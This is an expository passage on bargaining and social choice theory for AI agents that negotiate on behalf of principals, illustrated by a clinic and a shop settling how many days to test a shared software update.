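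Peitler's alternative divides each side's gain by that side's best possible gain and adds the results. Without limits, every plan in the update case scores the same. With the clinic's "at least six days" as a constraint, the score is (*t* − 2)/10 + (12 − *t*)/6, which is largest at six days. The same limit moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to 8.25 days, because that rule gives the clinic more when the shop's best gain falls. Peitler's rule instead gives each of the shop's remaining points more weight, because it divides them by a smaller number.

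### How alternating offers lead to the product

Axioms don't explain why two agents who each want the best deal would end up at the Nash solution, but Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model does. In the model, one party proposes a deal and the other either accepts it or makes a counteroffer, with no limit on the number of rounds. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes this model and a version in which every refusal risks ending the talks.

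Suppose this risk is 10% in the update case, and a collapse sends both sides to the substitute. A party that receives an offer compares it with 90% of what it could get by refusing and making its own proposal. If the party making a proposal can keep *x* of the 10 points, the other must receive at least 0.9*x*, so

10 − *x* = 0.9*x*,

and *x* is about 5.26. If the clinic goes first, it proposes about 7.26 days, and the shop accepts at once. If the shop goes first, it proposes about 6.74 days. No party can do better by changing its strategy at any stage, which is what game theorists call a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

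These two proposals have the same product of gains, about 24.9, because each party's gain is 10% lower when the other side makes the proposal. As the risk of collapse shrinks, the proposals move closer together but still have equal products. The seven-day plan, which has the largest product, lies between them, so they converge on it. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, offers a simpler intuition for an even split. The party with the larger share loses more if the talks break down, so it has less reason to be tough.

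Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, found that the result also holds when impatience makes the parties hurry, provided that the model uses the right fallback. The fallback is whatever follows a collapse if the main worry is that talks will suddenly collapse, or the result of talking forever without agreeing if the main worry is delay. Impatience also produces unequal weights if one side is more impatient than the other. If the clinic discounts future gains at twice the shop's rate, it gets a third of the 10 points, which corresponds to about 5.3 days of testing, or 6 if its hard limit applies.

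The prediction holds only if each side knows the other's preferences, neither can commit irrevocably to a demand, and there are only two sides. Binmore and colleagues describe a three-party example in which any division can be an equilibrium if the parties are fairly patient.

If each party loses a fixed amount per round of bargaining, rather than a fraction of its gains, the party that loses less gets everything when it makes the first offer. Charging software agents for each message could have this effect, so a tiny difference in price could determine the entire split.

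Another problem is that Rubinstein's model may not predict a single agreement when offers must be in whole units. When two people divide a dollar in whole cents and a round of delay reduces a party's gain by less than 1%, every division can be an equilibrium, because a party would rather wait than give up a cent. In the update case with whole days, one day is a tenth of the total gain, so any testing period from two to twelve days can be an equilibrium if a round of delay reduces a party's gain by less than 10%. Binmore and colleagues think that delay usually matters more than the smallest unit of money. But the smallest unit seems likely to matter more than delay for agents that exchange offers in seconds and bargain over whole days. Rubinstein's model may then give no reason to expect seven days rather than six or eight.

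The model does help to decide between the constraint and fallback encodings, because it distinguishes a collapse of the talks from an outside option, which a party takes by walking away. Suppose the clinic could leave for another program worth 4 to it, while a deadlock would still be worth 0. When bargaining costs are small, the clinic expects a gain of 5 from the shop, so its threat to leave is not credible and the deal stays at seven days. If the other program is worth 6, the shop has to offer eight days to keep the clinic. The Nash solution gives the same results when "at least six" and "at least eight" are constraints. Using the outside option as the fallback would give nine and ten days instead.

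Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) call that use of the fallback naive in *An outside option experiment*. They tested the conventional prediction against the prediction that an outside option matters only if a bargainer would otherwise take it, and the latter performed well. Their experiment didn't test hard limits, but a limit is similar to an outside option in the relevant way because the clinic gets nothing from it during a deadlock.

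The prediction also depends on when a party can leave. In Binmore and colleagues' model, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. If a party can also leave as soon as the other side refuses its own offer, as in a deal over the phone, it can present that offer as final. There are then several equilibria, and the other side believes the offer is final in only some of them. Software agents that can close a connection at any moment are closer to the phone case.

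## Whether cautious users get worse deals

A principal's utilities reflect its attitude to risk, so a clinic that becomes more cautious may get a different deal even if its agent bargains exactly as before. The best-known result on this question is that the more cautious side gets less when the two sides are dividing something certain and the only risk is failing to agree. In the update case, however, the agreement itself can go wrong, and a more cautious clinic gets more testing.

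### Dividing something certain

Suppose two parties split one unit of money, and neither gets anything if they can't agree. One is risk-neutral, so its utility is its share, *x*. The other is risk-averse, and its utility is the square root of what remains, √(1 − *x*). Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through this case. The Nash solution maximises

*x*√(1 − *x*),

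which is largest at *x* = 2/3, so the cautious party gets 1/3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which equalises the two sides' fractions of their best gains (here 1 each), sets *x* equal to √(1 − *x*), so the cautious party gets about 0.38. The rule that Peitler prefers adds the two fractions instead, and it would leave the cautious party with only 1/4.

The Nash solution moves away from an equal split because shifting money from the cautious party to the risk-neutral party raises the product of their utilities. Shifting 0.01 raises the risk-neutral party's utility by 2%. The cautious party loses 2% of its money, but its utility is the square root of its money, so it falls by only about 1%. The product keeps rising until the risk-neutral party has 2/3 and the cautious party has 1/3.

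The cautious party also can't push as hard for a larger share. To get 0.51 instead of 0.50, the risk-neutral party would accept almost a 2% chance that the talks collapse, while the cautious party would accept only about 1%. A third of the money gives the cautious party 58% of its maximum utility and leaves the other party with 67%, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves a little money back to the cautious party.

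Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this disadvantage is general under both rules. If one bargainer is more risk-averse than another about every possible gamble, any opponent does better against the more risk-averse one. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) shows why the comparison must hold for every gamble. Consider a party that gets 90% of its possible utility from the first tenth of the money, and the last 10% at an even rate from the rest. It is risk-neutral about any gamble between shares above a tenth, so the square-root party is more cautious about all of those. Yet against the same risk-neutral opponent, both rules give this party only a tenth of the money, less than the square-root party gets, because it would lose a lot without a deal and gains little from a larger share.

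So the weakness comes from fear of ending up with nothing or almost nothing. When a user signs up, an agent might collect a general rating of their willingness to take risks, but that rating would not measure how much they fear a breakdown.

It is also odd for a theory to make the division of a guaranteed sum depend on people's attitudes to risk. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, trace this to expected utility theory, which uses one curve to describe both how a person values extra money and how they feel about gambles. They repeat the analysis with a theory by Menahem Yaari that separates the two. In Yaari's theory, a cautious person might treat a 50% chance of £100 as worth only £25, but would still value a guaranteed £100 exactly twice as much as a guaranteed £50. Two such people would split the money equally under the Nash solution, however cautious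 either was, though a model in which each refusal risks ending the talks gives different results. A principal who is careful with gambles but values each pound equally therefore has some reason to object if its agent accepts a third of the money.

### When the agreement can be worse than no deal

*Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) examines agreements that might leave one side worse off than if the talks had failed. Being more cautious can then help a bargainer, because the other side has to offer better terms to make the risk worth taking.

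Suppose an agreement can lead to two outcomes. Outcome A gives the cautious party 1 and the other party 0.2. Outcome B gives the cautious party −*L* and the other party 1. No deal gives both 0. The two sides bargain over *p*, the probability of A. The cautious party's expected gain is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* and the other's is 1 − 0.8*p*, so the Nash solution maximises

(*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*)(1 − 0.8*p*).

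The maximum is at

*p* = (1 + 1.8*L*) / (1.6(1 + *L*)),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than that. A larger *L* means that the cautious party minds outcome B more.

| *L* | Lowest chance of A that the cautious party would accept | Chance of A under the Nash solution | Other party's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 62.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 79% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.5% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 75% | 100% | 0.20 |

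When *L* rises from 0.5 to 1, the chance of the bad outcome falls from 21% to 12.5%. With the square-root party, caution meant fearing no deal, because that was the worst result. Here no deal is safe, so the cautious party is more willing to accept it.

In the update case, the shop also waits longer when the clinic is more cautious. With the clinic valuing an outage at −90 and no hard limits, the Nash solution was seven days. If the clinic valued an outage at −190, its gain from *t* days would be 2(*t* − 7), so it would refuse anything under seven days, and the Nash solution would be 9.5 days. At −40, the solution would be two days. With the original hard limits in force, the wait would be eight days at −190, seven at −90 and six at −40.

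This also gives the clinic a reason to exaggerate. If its true figure is −90 but its agent convinces the shop that it is −190, the agent could get 9.5 days, and the clinic's real gain would be 7.5 instead of 5. When two sides divide something certain, they instead have a reason to look bold.

### Risky fallbacks and long waits

The clinic's advantage depends on having a safe substitute. Zilcha, Zhou and Safra (1990), in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Risky Outcomes*, extended the analysis to uncertain fallbacks. Li, Sun and colleagues, in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, separate two effects of a party becoming more cautious in such cases. The party bargains more weakly, which helps its opponent, and the total gain from agreeing changes. If the agreement is riskier than the fallback, the total gain tends to shrink, and the opponent may lose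 overall. If the fallback is riskier, the total gain tends to grow, and the opponent benefits from both effects.

Insurance is the clearest example of a risky fallback, because a client who can't agree with an insurer carries the whole risk alone. Li and colleagues show that an insurer always does better with a more cautious client, even if the insurer is cautious too. When the insurer is risk-neutral, the more cautious client pays a higher premium and gets less cover.

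When an employer and a cautious worker bargain over pay that depends partly on output, the worker's caution can help or hurt the employer. The employer gains if output hardly depends on luck, because the worker settles for less, but loses if luck matters a great deal, because exposing a cautious worker to uncertain pay is expensive.

Caution may also make no difference. Suppose the clinic will keep an older program if the talks fail, and that program is just as useful but has a 5% chance of an outage. The clinic then gains from a deal only if the deal lowers that chance. Doubling its dislike of outages can double its gain from every plan, but the Nash solution doesn't depend on the scale of a party's utilities, so the number of days stays the same.

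Whether caution hurts a party also depends on how the two sides negotiate. In Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, both parties demand the same share, which is more than half, and can only hold out or give in. The more cautious types give in sooner. But when the two sides come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, a party is worse off facing a more cautious opponent. A cautious opponent will keep waiting only if the other party is likely to give in soon, so in equilibrium that party gives in sooner. In a version where the parties choose their opening demands, the bolder ones can gain by pretending to be cautious. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* finds that caution can raise a party's payoff even when two fully informed parties take turns making offers.

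*Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1988) reports three experiments with people. The results supported the predictions that risk-averse bargainers usually get worse deals, but get better ones when an agreement might turn out worse than no deal. However, these effects may have been smaller than those of focal points, which are obvious deals such as an even split.

White's *Prudence in Bargaining* predicts that a cautious party usually receives more if its own payoff becomes uncertain, because the uncertainty makes it bargain more patiently. The laboratory study *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* found that people who carried the risk could benefit. But the less cautious among them benefited more, which the theory had not predicted, and uncertain sums led to more failed talks. These experiments tested people bargaining over payoffs, not AI agents or safety limits.

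### Risks that the two sides can divide

So far the parties' different attitudes to risk have only affected who gets more. They can also give both sides a reason to trade. Suppose the clinic and the shop run a joint project that breaks even on average but may make a profit or a loss. Its result, in thousands of dollars, follows a bell curve with a variance of 8. Economists can express risk tolerance as a number, with higher numbers for people who mind risk less. In a standard model, a party that takes a share *s* of the project bears a cost of

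*s*² × 8 / (2 × tolerance),

meaning that it would pay this much to be rid of the uncertainty. Let the clinic's tolerance be 1 and the shop's 3.

| Clinic's share | Shop's share | Cost to clinic | Cost to shop | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Giving the more tolerant party the whole project is no better than splitting it equally, because each party's cost rises with the square of its share. The best split is proportional to tolerance, with a quarter for the clinic and three quarters for the shop. *The Dynamics of Optimal Risk Sharing* (2014) calls the equivalent formula for risk aversion well known. Moving from 50/50 to 25/75 saves the clinic $750 and costs the shop about $417, so both are better off if the clinic pays the shop any amount between those figures.

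The general condition comes from Karl Borch's 1962 work on how insurers share risks. Baqaee and Watt (2010), in *Sharing a Risky Cake*, show that the Nash solution satisfies it. If an extra dollar is worth twice as much to one party as to the other after a good result, it must also be worth twice as much after a bad one. Otherwise the two could gain by moving money between good and bad results. When one party is risk-neutral, it should take all the risk and pay the cautious party a fixed sum, which gets smaller the more cautious that party is. Baqaee and Watt suspect that a cautious party also gets less on average when both sides are cautious, but they have no proof.

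Wilson (1968) extended this kind of analysis to syndicates, groups that make a joint decision and share the proceeds. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected his main result. When members disagree about the probabilities, fixed percentage shares plus fixed payments are enough to make a syndicate possible, but other contracts can work too. *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision* shows that a group can rank two gambles without first settling who gets what if its members' utility functions belong to a family that includes the one in this example. Two agents whose principals have utility functions in that family could choose the best project first and negotiate how to split the money afterwards.

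### Paying for a risk they can't divide

An outage of the shared program is different because it affects both sides at once, and the clinic can't take on just a quarter of it. One side can still pay the other to shift some of the consequences.

Suppose the shop promises to pay the clinic if an outage happens, and one unit of money is worth one point of utility to each. A payment of 100 would raise the clinic's utility after an outage from −90 to 10, the value of a smooth update. Each day cut from testing adds one percentage point to the chance of an outage, so it would add 1 to the shop's expected payment, which equals the shop's gain from closing the hole a day sooner. The shop would then have no reason to rush, but it would also gain nothing from the deal, so the clinic would have to pay some of the money back as a fixed sum.

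A payment that depends on the outcome is especially useful when the two sides disagree about the odds. If the shop puts the chance of an outage at 3% and the clinic puts it at 6%, a promise to pay 50 after an outage costs the shop 1.5 by its own estimate and is worth 3 to the clinic. *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) proposes a related system for whole markets. Each participant's payment depends on how far its action differs from the average and on a result that everyone can observe, so nobody has to reveal private information about the harm.

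However, compensating the clinic does not lower the chance of an outage, so its hard limit still applies. Some patients may also gain nothing from any payment to the clinic.

### Letting agents put a price on risk

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle many harms between themselves if bargaining is cheap. A factory could pay its neighbour to put up with some smoke, and both might prefer this to a ban or no limit. But finding everyone affected and agreeing on terms usually costs too much. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on markets with AI agents, expects agents to reduce these costs dramatically. In a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, Obadia (2026) imagines agents that negotiate for people and check that others keep their promises.

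Seb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes the fullest case for letting agents bargain over harms in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. In one example, a child with asthma lives on a street that a delivery truck wants to use. The family's agent sets a high price for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent either pays it or takes another road. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents drop the price to zero. A general ban on trucks would apply regardless of how serious the harm was or how essential the journey.

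Payments appeal to cautious people because they can buy the safety they want. Suppose the clinic values an outage at −190 and neither hard limit applies. Without payments, the Nash solution is 9.5 days of testing, with gains of 5 for the clinic and 2.5 for the shop. With payments, the two sides would test for 12 days and the clinic would pay the shop 5, leaving each with a gain of 5.

That result depends on who holds the right at the start. If the shop may install the update after two days without the clinic's consent, and the clinic can't switch to a substitute in time, the clinic must pay the shop to wait.

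| Clinic's utility for an outage | Payment for 12 days if either side can refuse | Payment for 12 days if the shop can act alone |
|---|---|---|
| −190 | 5 | 15 |
| −290 | 5 | 20 |

Under the Nash solution, a more cautious clinic pays no more if it can refuse the risk, because twelve days of testing removes the risk completely and the substitute is safe. If it can't refuse, it pays more for the same twelve days of testing, like the worried insurance client.

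Krier accepts that the starting rights affect who ends up richer, and would leave those rights to existing law and democratic politics. He also accepts that wealth affects what people will pay. A poor farmer may sell a rich factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now, even if the pollution hurts him badly. The square-root party may get a small share for the same reason, since the first few dollars matter most to someone who has little. Krier suggests using equal votes instead of bids for some community decisions. He also suggests giving everyone a basic allowance for agent services, though the farmer would still need cash even with a better negotiator.

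Another problem is that some limits cannot be traded for money. Krier would keep catastrophic risks, such as engineered pathogens, out of the market and have the state forbid them. Smaller limits are harder to handle. He worries about residents who demand absurd prices to block a building project, and one of his remedies is a recurring tax on whatever price they name. At 1%, a resident who asked for $10 million would owe $100,000 a year. The tax would discourage bluffing, but it would fall hardest on people who sincerely refuse, since no finite price would make them accept the risk. A clinic with a hard limit on outages would be in that position. An agent would therefore need a way to refuse that isn't treated as a very high bid.

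Prices can also reward people for threatening harm. If the family has a right to clean air, the haulier pays to use the street. But if the haulier has a right to use the street, the family pays it to stay away, and it could make money by planning unnecessary routes past the homes of children with asthma. Krier says that coercion is a matter for the state, not bargaining. But an agent that receives a planned route can't easily tell whether the truck would have come anyway. Publishing a price for each harm makes such threats more of a problem, because it shows which families would pay most to avoid a harm.

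Even honest agents might not make everyone better off. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports a warning from *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could produce poor market outcomes even if each user has good reason to adopt one, partly because agents may affect people outside the deal. *AI Mediators* (2026) argues that someone should therefore mediate how agents are designed, with fairness and efficiency in mind, and tries this on automated bargaining agents.

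## Ranking plans for the whole group

In bargaining theory, each side's fallback affects the deal, which is why the shop could refuse eight days of testing when it had a cheaper substitute. Social choice theory leaves out the fallback and ranks the plans by a single standard for the whole group. Someone who owned both businesses would probably choose this way. An arbiter both sides trust could do the same, or the clinic and the shop could agree on a standard before any dispute arises.

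### Adding up utilities

The best-known result about such standards is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every member of a group maximises expected utility, that the group's own ranking does so too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two plans whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference:

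W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

To see why, suppose one plan gives the clinic and the shop a utility of 5 each, and another uses a coin toss to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Each side expects 5 either way and is indifferent, so the group must be indifferent too. A group that maximises expected utility values the toss at the average of its utilities for the two results, so its utility for (5, 5) must equal that average. The same argument works for other plans and other odds, so the group's utility must rise at a constant rate with each member's utility, as it does in a weighted sum.

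This excludes some standards that sound fairer. A group that ranks results by how well the worse-off side does would prefer 4 for each side to either (10, 0) or (0, 10). It would then refuse a coin toss between those two results, although each side expects 5 from the toss and would get only 4 otherwise.

Harsanyi saw the theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best action produces the most total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen disagreed, and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) revisit that dispute. The utilities in the theorem represent people's choices between lotteries and may not measure how well off anyone is. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection".

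The weights have a similar problem, because nobody can separate them from the utilities. If the shop doubles all its utilities and the group halves the shop's weight, the ranking stays the same. A rule that counts both sides equally therefore needs a common unit, as the equal-gains solution does. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* shows that the weights can often be identified when people's preferences depart from expected utility theory, but Harsanyi's theorem assumes that preferences follow that theory.

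In the update case, the two gains always add up to 10, so an unweighted sum can't choose between the plans. If the clinic has weight *w* and the shop has weight 1 − *w*, the total is

*w*(*t* − 2) + (1 − *w*)(12 − *t*) = 12 − 14*w* + (2*w* − 1)*t*.

With *w* at 0.51, each extra day adds 0.02 to the total, so the best plan would be twelve days, but the shop's hard limit reduces it to eight. With *w* at 0.49, the best plan would be two days, but the clinic's limit raises it to six. The weighted Nash solution changes much less, from 7.1 days to 6.9.

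The sum is highest at one end of the range because each day of testing takes exactly as much from the shop as it gives the clinic. In real testing, the first days find the most faults, so the sum could peak somewhere in between. But when the sum peaks at an end, a principal has a strong reason to exaggerate its limit. With *w* at 0.51, the shop could shorten testing by a day just by declaring that it never accepts more than seven days.

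### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem covers only groups that agree on the probabilities. Members who disagree about them may all favour the same plan for incompatible reasons.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country with old crafts and a peaceful way of life. A bridge would connect it to a neighbour that has modernised quickly. Some of its people dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring in foreign goods and habits that will replace it. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience and change nothing else. Both groups therefore want the bridge, but they can't both be right about what it will do. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity.

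The argument assumes that someone who ranks plans for a group needs reasons, and that a preference alone is not a reason. If the only available reasons are the members' own, and those reasons conflict, the shared preference doesn't settle how to rank the plans. Building the bridge may still be a good idea, but an organisation deciding whether to fund it can't justify it by pointing out that everyone agrees.

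*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If a man's chance of winning is *p*, his expected utility from fighting is *p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. Both men want to fight only because each thinks his own chance of winning is higher than that.

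Gilboa and colleagues propose that a group should have to follow its members' shared preferences only when the members also agree on the probabilities. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when its utilities and probabilities are both weighted sums of the members' own. In the duel, the two men's utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, so a group that counts them equally ranks the duel below no duel. Mongin had earlier proved that, under fairly general conditions, a group that maximises expected utility and follows every unanimous preference, even when the members disagree on probabilities, must copy one member's probabilities or utilities. Under a stronger form of unanimity, no consistent ranking exists.

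Combining people's probabilities can go wrong when each person knows something the others don't. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. Suppose 10% of the balls are white, and each person estimates the chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Someone who drew white will say 10%, because the number is even only if the other person drew white too. If both say 10%, so does any average of their answers. But an observer who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the chance is 100%.

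*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) criticises the restricted condition on similar grounds, because it can force a group to go against what all its members would prefer after pooling their information. The agents should therefore exchange evidence before anyone averages their estimates. If the clinic's and the shop's tests have each found a different warning sign, the update may be riskier than either side thinks.

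Mongin also thinks unanimity can be spurious when nothing is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Some people want only the first effect and others only the second, but both groups accept the bridge. Mongin gives this agreement no weight either. That seems too strict for agents with separate principals, because the two sides in a trade nearly always want different things from it. The clinic might accept seven days of testing because that is long enough to find most faults, and the shop because it is short enough to keep intruders out.

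In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) more usefully distinguish trade based on different tastes, which is fine because tastes can't be wrong, from trade based on incompatible beliefs, which may mean that someone is mistaken. They count a deal as an improvement only if there is some shared belief about the odds under which each side would still want it.

The shop's earlier promise to pay the clinic 50 after an outage can fail this test. Suppose the clinic pays 2 for the promise. The shop expects to gain 0.5 because it puts the chance of an outage at 3%, and the clinic expects to gain 1 because it puts the chance at 6%. But if they shared an estimate, one side's expected profit would be the other's expected loss, so if both value money the same way in all circumstances, the contract is just a bet. The promise passes the test if an outage would leave the clinic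 short of cash. At a shared estimate slightly below 4%, the shop would then expect a small profit and the clinic would get insurance worth buying.

Two firms may well be entitled to bet with their own money, but the objection is more serious when the bet leads them to install an update too early and exposes patients to an outage. Hard limits don't fully prevent this, because an agent has to rely on someone's estimate to check whether a plan meets a 6% limit. If the clinic's agent wrongly put the chance of an outage after five days of testing at 3%, it would accept a plan that the clinic had meant to forbid.

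### Agreement about the odds but not about risk

Simon Blessenohl argued in *Risk Attitudes and Social Choice* (2020) that following people's shared preferences can conflict with other plausible principles, even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. As Cibinel describes the dilemma in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), someone choosing for people with different attitudes to risk must sometimes pick either an act that everyone likes less than another or an act that is sure to turn out worse than another.

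Suppose the clinic and the shop must choose between two contracts for a joint project that has a 50% chance of success. The figures below are each side's benefits, measured on a common scale that excludes attitudes to risk.

| Contract | If the project succeeds (clinic, shop) | If it fails (clinic, shop) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.1, 5.1 | 0.1, 5.1 |
| B | 5, 10 | 5, 0 |

The clinic is cautious and prefers 5 for certain to an even chance of 10.1 or 0.1. The shop enjoys risk and prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to 5.1 for certain. Both therefore prefer contract B. But whether the project succeeds or fails, the better-off side under contract A gets more than the better-off side under B, and the worse-off side under A gets more than the worse-off side under B. Anyone who doesn't mind which side gets which amount should therefore prefer A's result in both cases.

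The conflict depends on three principles. A group should follow its members' unanimous preferences, a plan that is sure to have a better result is a better plan, and swapping two people's benefits makes a result neither better nor worse. Nobody in the example has a mistaken belief, so the objection to spurious unanimity doesn't help. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, suggests that we could avoid some of these conflicts by applying the same attitude to risk, especially a neutral one, to everybody instead of deferring to individual attitudes.

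Pettigrew (2023), in *Utilitarianism and risk*, is willing to override a unanimous preference. In one case, two cautious people can either receive 2 units of benefit each for certain or let a stock index decide which of them gets 5 and which gets nothing. Both prefer the certain 2, but the gamble always produces a total of 5, while the safe option produces only 4. Pettigrew argues that the decision-maker mainly has to justify its probabilities and attitude to risk to them, not the choice itself. Each person was considering their own benefit, while the decision-maker was comparing totals. This argument may satisfy a utilitarian official, but an agent bargaining for the clinic has no authority to sign a contract that both principals reject.

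Another response is to deny that benefits are all that matters in judging a result. *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) compares a policy that gives two people a benefit of 5 each with one that gives 10 to one of them, chosen by chance, and nothing to the other. If both people like risk, following their preferences makes the gamble better, so at least one of its unequal results must be better than the equal one. If both dislike risk, the equal result must be better. The benefits are the same in both cases, so something other than benefits must make the difference. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) instead concludes from a similar case that someone who follows people's preferences there can't be a consequentialist, because that person cares about more than how good the outcomes are.

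Theories that give up the focus on benefits have problems too. Cibinel proves that they either fail to respect people's welfare in an important way or favour some people over others because of their attitudes to risk, even when nothing is uncertain. Adding up the utilities in the update case leads to the second problem, because those utilities already include attitudes to risk. As in bargaining, one side's dislike of gambling can then affect how the group divides a guaranteed sum. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2020) shows that no standard can be rational, respect individual preferences and leave attitudes to risk out of riskless choices.

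If the benefits are in money, the clinic and the shop can avoid the dilemma. Contract A gives them a total of 15.2 if the project succeeds and 5.2 if it fails. They could sign it and agree that the clinic always gets 5.1 and the shop gets the rest, which would be 10.1 or 0.1. Both would then do better than under contract B. The dilemma remains for benefits they can't transfer to each other, such as patients' health.

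### Sen's paradox and protected spheres

A group standard may also cover choices that should be left to one member. The group could let each member decide certain matters alone, but Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that even a very small set of such matters can conflict with unanimity, the rule that the group must prefer one plan to another if every member does.

In Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned in Britain for its sex scenes. Either Mr Prude reads it, Mr Lewd reads it, or it stays on the shelf. According to Econlib, Prude most wants it to stay on the shelf, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it on the shelf.

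If each man decides what he reads, leaving the book on the shelf ranks above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it ranks above leaving it on the shelf. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the ranking is circular and every option ranks below another. Sen showed that any method that follows unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of options each will produce such a circle for some preferences. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) discusses what this means for law, where a right to read a book that others disapprove of can lead to a result that everyone likes less than an alternative.

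The clinic and the shop could face the same problem if they shared a single licence for a new AI assistant that might leak data. The clinic would prefer that nobody use it, but would rather use it carefully itself than have the shop use it carelessly. The shop thinks the clinic is too timid and would most like the clinic to try it, but would rather use it itself than leave the licence unused. If each side controls its own computers, the clinic declines and the shop uses the assistant, although both would have preferred that the clinic use it. Protected spheres can therefore leave everyone worse off when principals care about each other's choices.

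One solution is a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Both would prefer this to Lewd reading it. The contract would not take away their rights, because they would be choosing to trade them. But Prude would rather leave the book unread, so he has a reason to cheat, and checking whether he reads it at home would invade his privacy. The clinic and the shop could check a similar promise more easily, because a log can record which computers have run the assistant.

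Another solution, proposed by the philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1974, is for a person's right to give way when using it would backfire. If Prude refuses the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. Prude's right therefore gives way, and he reads the book. A different option is to disregard preferences about other people's private affairs. The two men's shared preference for Prude reading the book then no longer counts, and Lewd reads it. Some philosophers influenced by John Stuart Mill instead require everyone to agree on a code of rights, but not on each result of using those rights.

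These solutions treat Prude's reluctance as something he can trade or set aside. If the clinic has a hard limit against running the assistant, its agent can't sign the contract, and making the clinic's right conditional would override the limit. If the agents respect the limit, the shop gets the assistant, even though both sides would prefer the clinic to use it. If the clinic only dislikes the assistant, its agent could trade that preference away, ideally after asking the clinic.

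### Votes and vetoes in larger groups

Voting only requires each principal to rank the plans, so it doesn't need a common unit of utility. Suppose three shops and two clinics share the program and can test it for 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 days. Every shop prefers the shorter of any two plans, and every clinic prefers the longer.

Under majority rule, the shops get two days, which leaves a 10% chance of an outage and gives the clinics no gain. Requiring unanimity protects the clinics but doesn't determine a plan. Without hard limits, all five principals would accept any plan of four to ten days rather than move to their substitutes, but they disagree about which of any two plans is better.

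Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, compared these two rules in an experiment on people's choices under risk. In tasks with a correct answer, both the voting rule and the group's discussion affected the decisions. AI agents might also vote differently after exchanging arguments, but the experiment didn't test that.

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed a compromise in 1981 called the proportional veto. It allows members who act together to strike out a share of the plans that roughly matches their share of the votes. If *k* of the *n* members join forces and there are *m* plans, they can strike out the largest whole number of plans below

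*mk*/*n*.

The three shops can strike out three of the six plans, because 6 × 3/5 is 3.6, and they remove 12, 10 and 8 days. The two clinics can strike out two, because 6 × 2/5 is 2.4, and they remove 2 and 4 days. That leaves the six-day plan, which happens to respect both sides' original hard limits.

If one of the clinics were a shop, the four shops could strike out four plans and the remaining clinic only one. The result would be four days, with an 8% chance of an outage, which breaks the clinic's 6% limit. To enforce that limit, the clinic would need to strike out both two and four days, but it can strike out only one. A proportional veto therefore can't replace hard limits. The group could instead apply every limit first and then vote only on six, seven and eight days.

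| Members | Plans in the vote | Majority rule | Proportional veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 shops, 2 clinics | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 days | 2 days | 6 days |
| 4 shops, 1 clinic | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 days | 2 days | 4 days |
| 3 shops, 2 clinics | 6, 7, 8 days | 6 days | 7 days |
| 4 shops, 1 clinic | 6, 7, 8 days | 6 days | 6 days |

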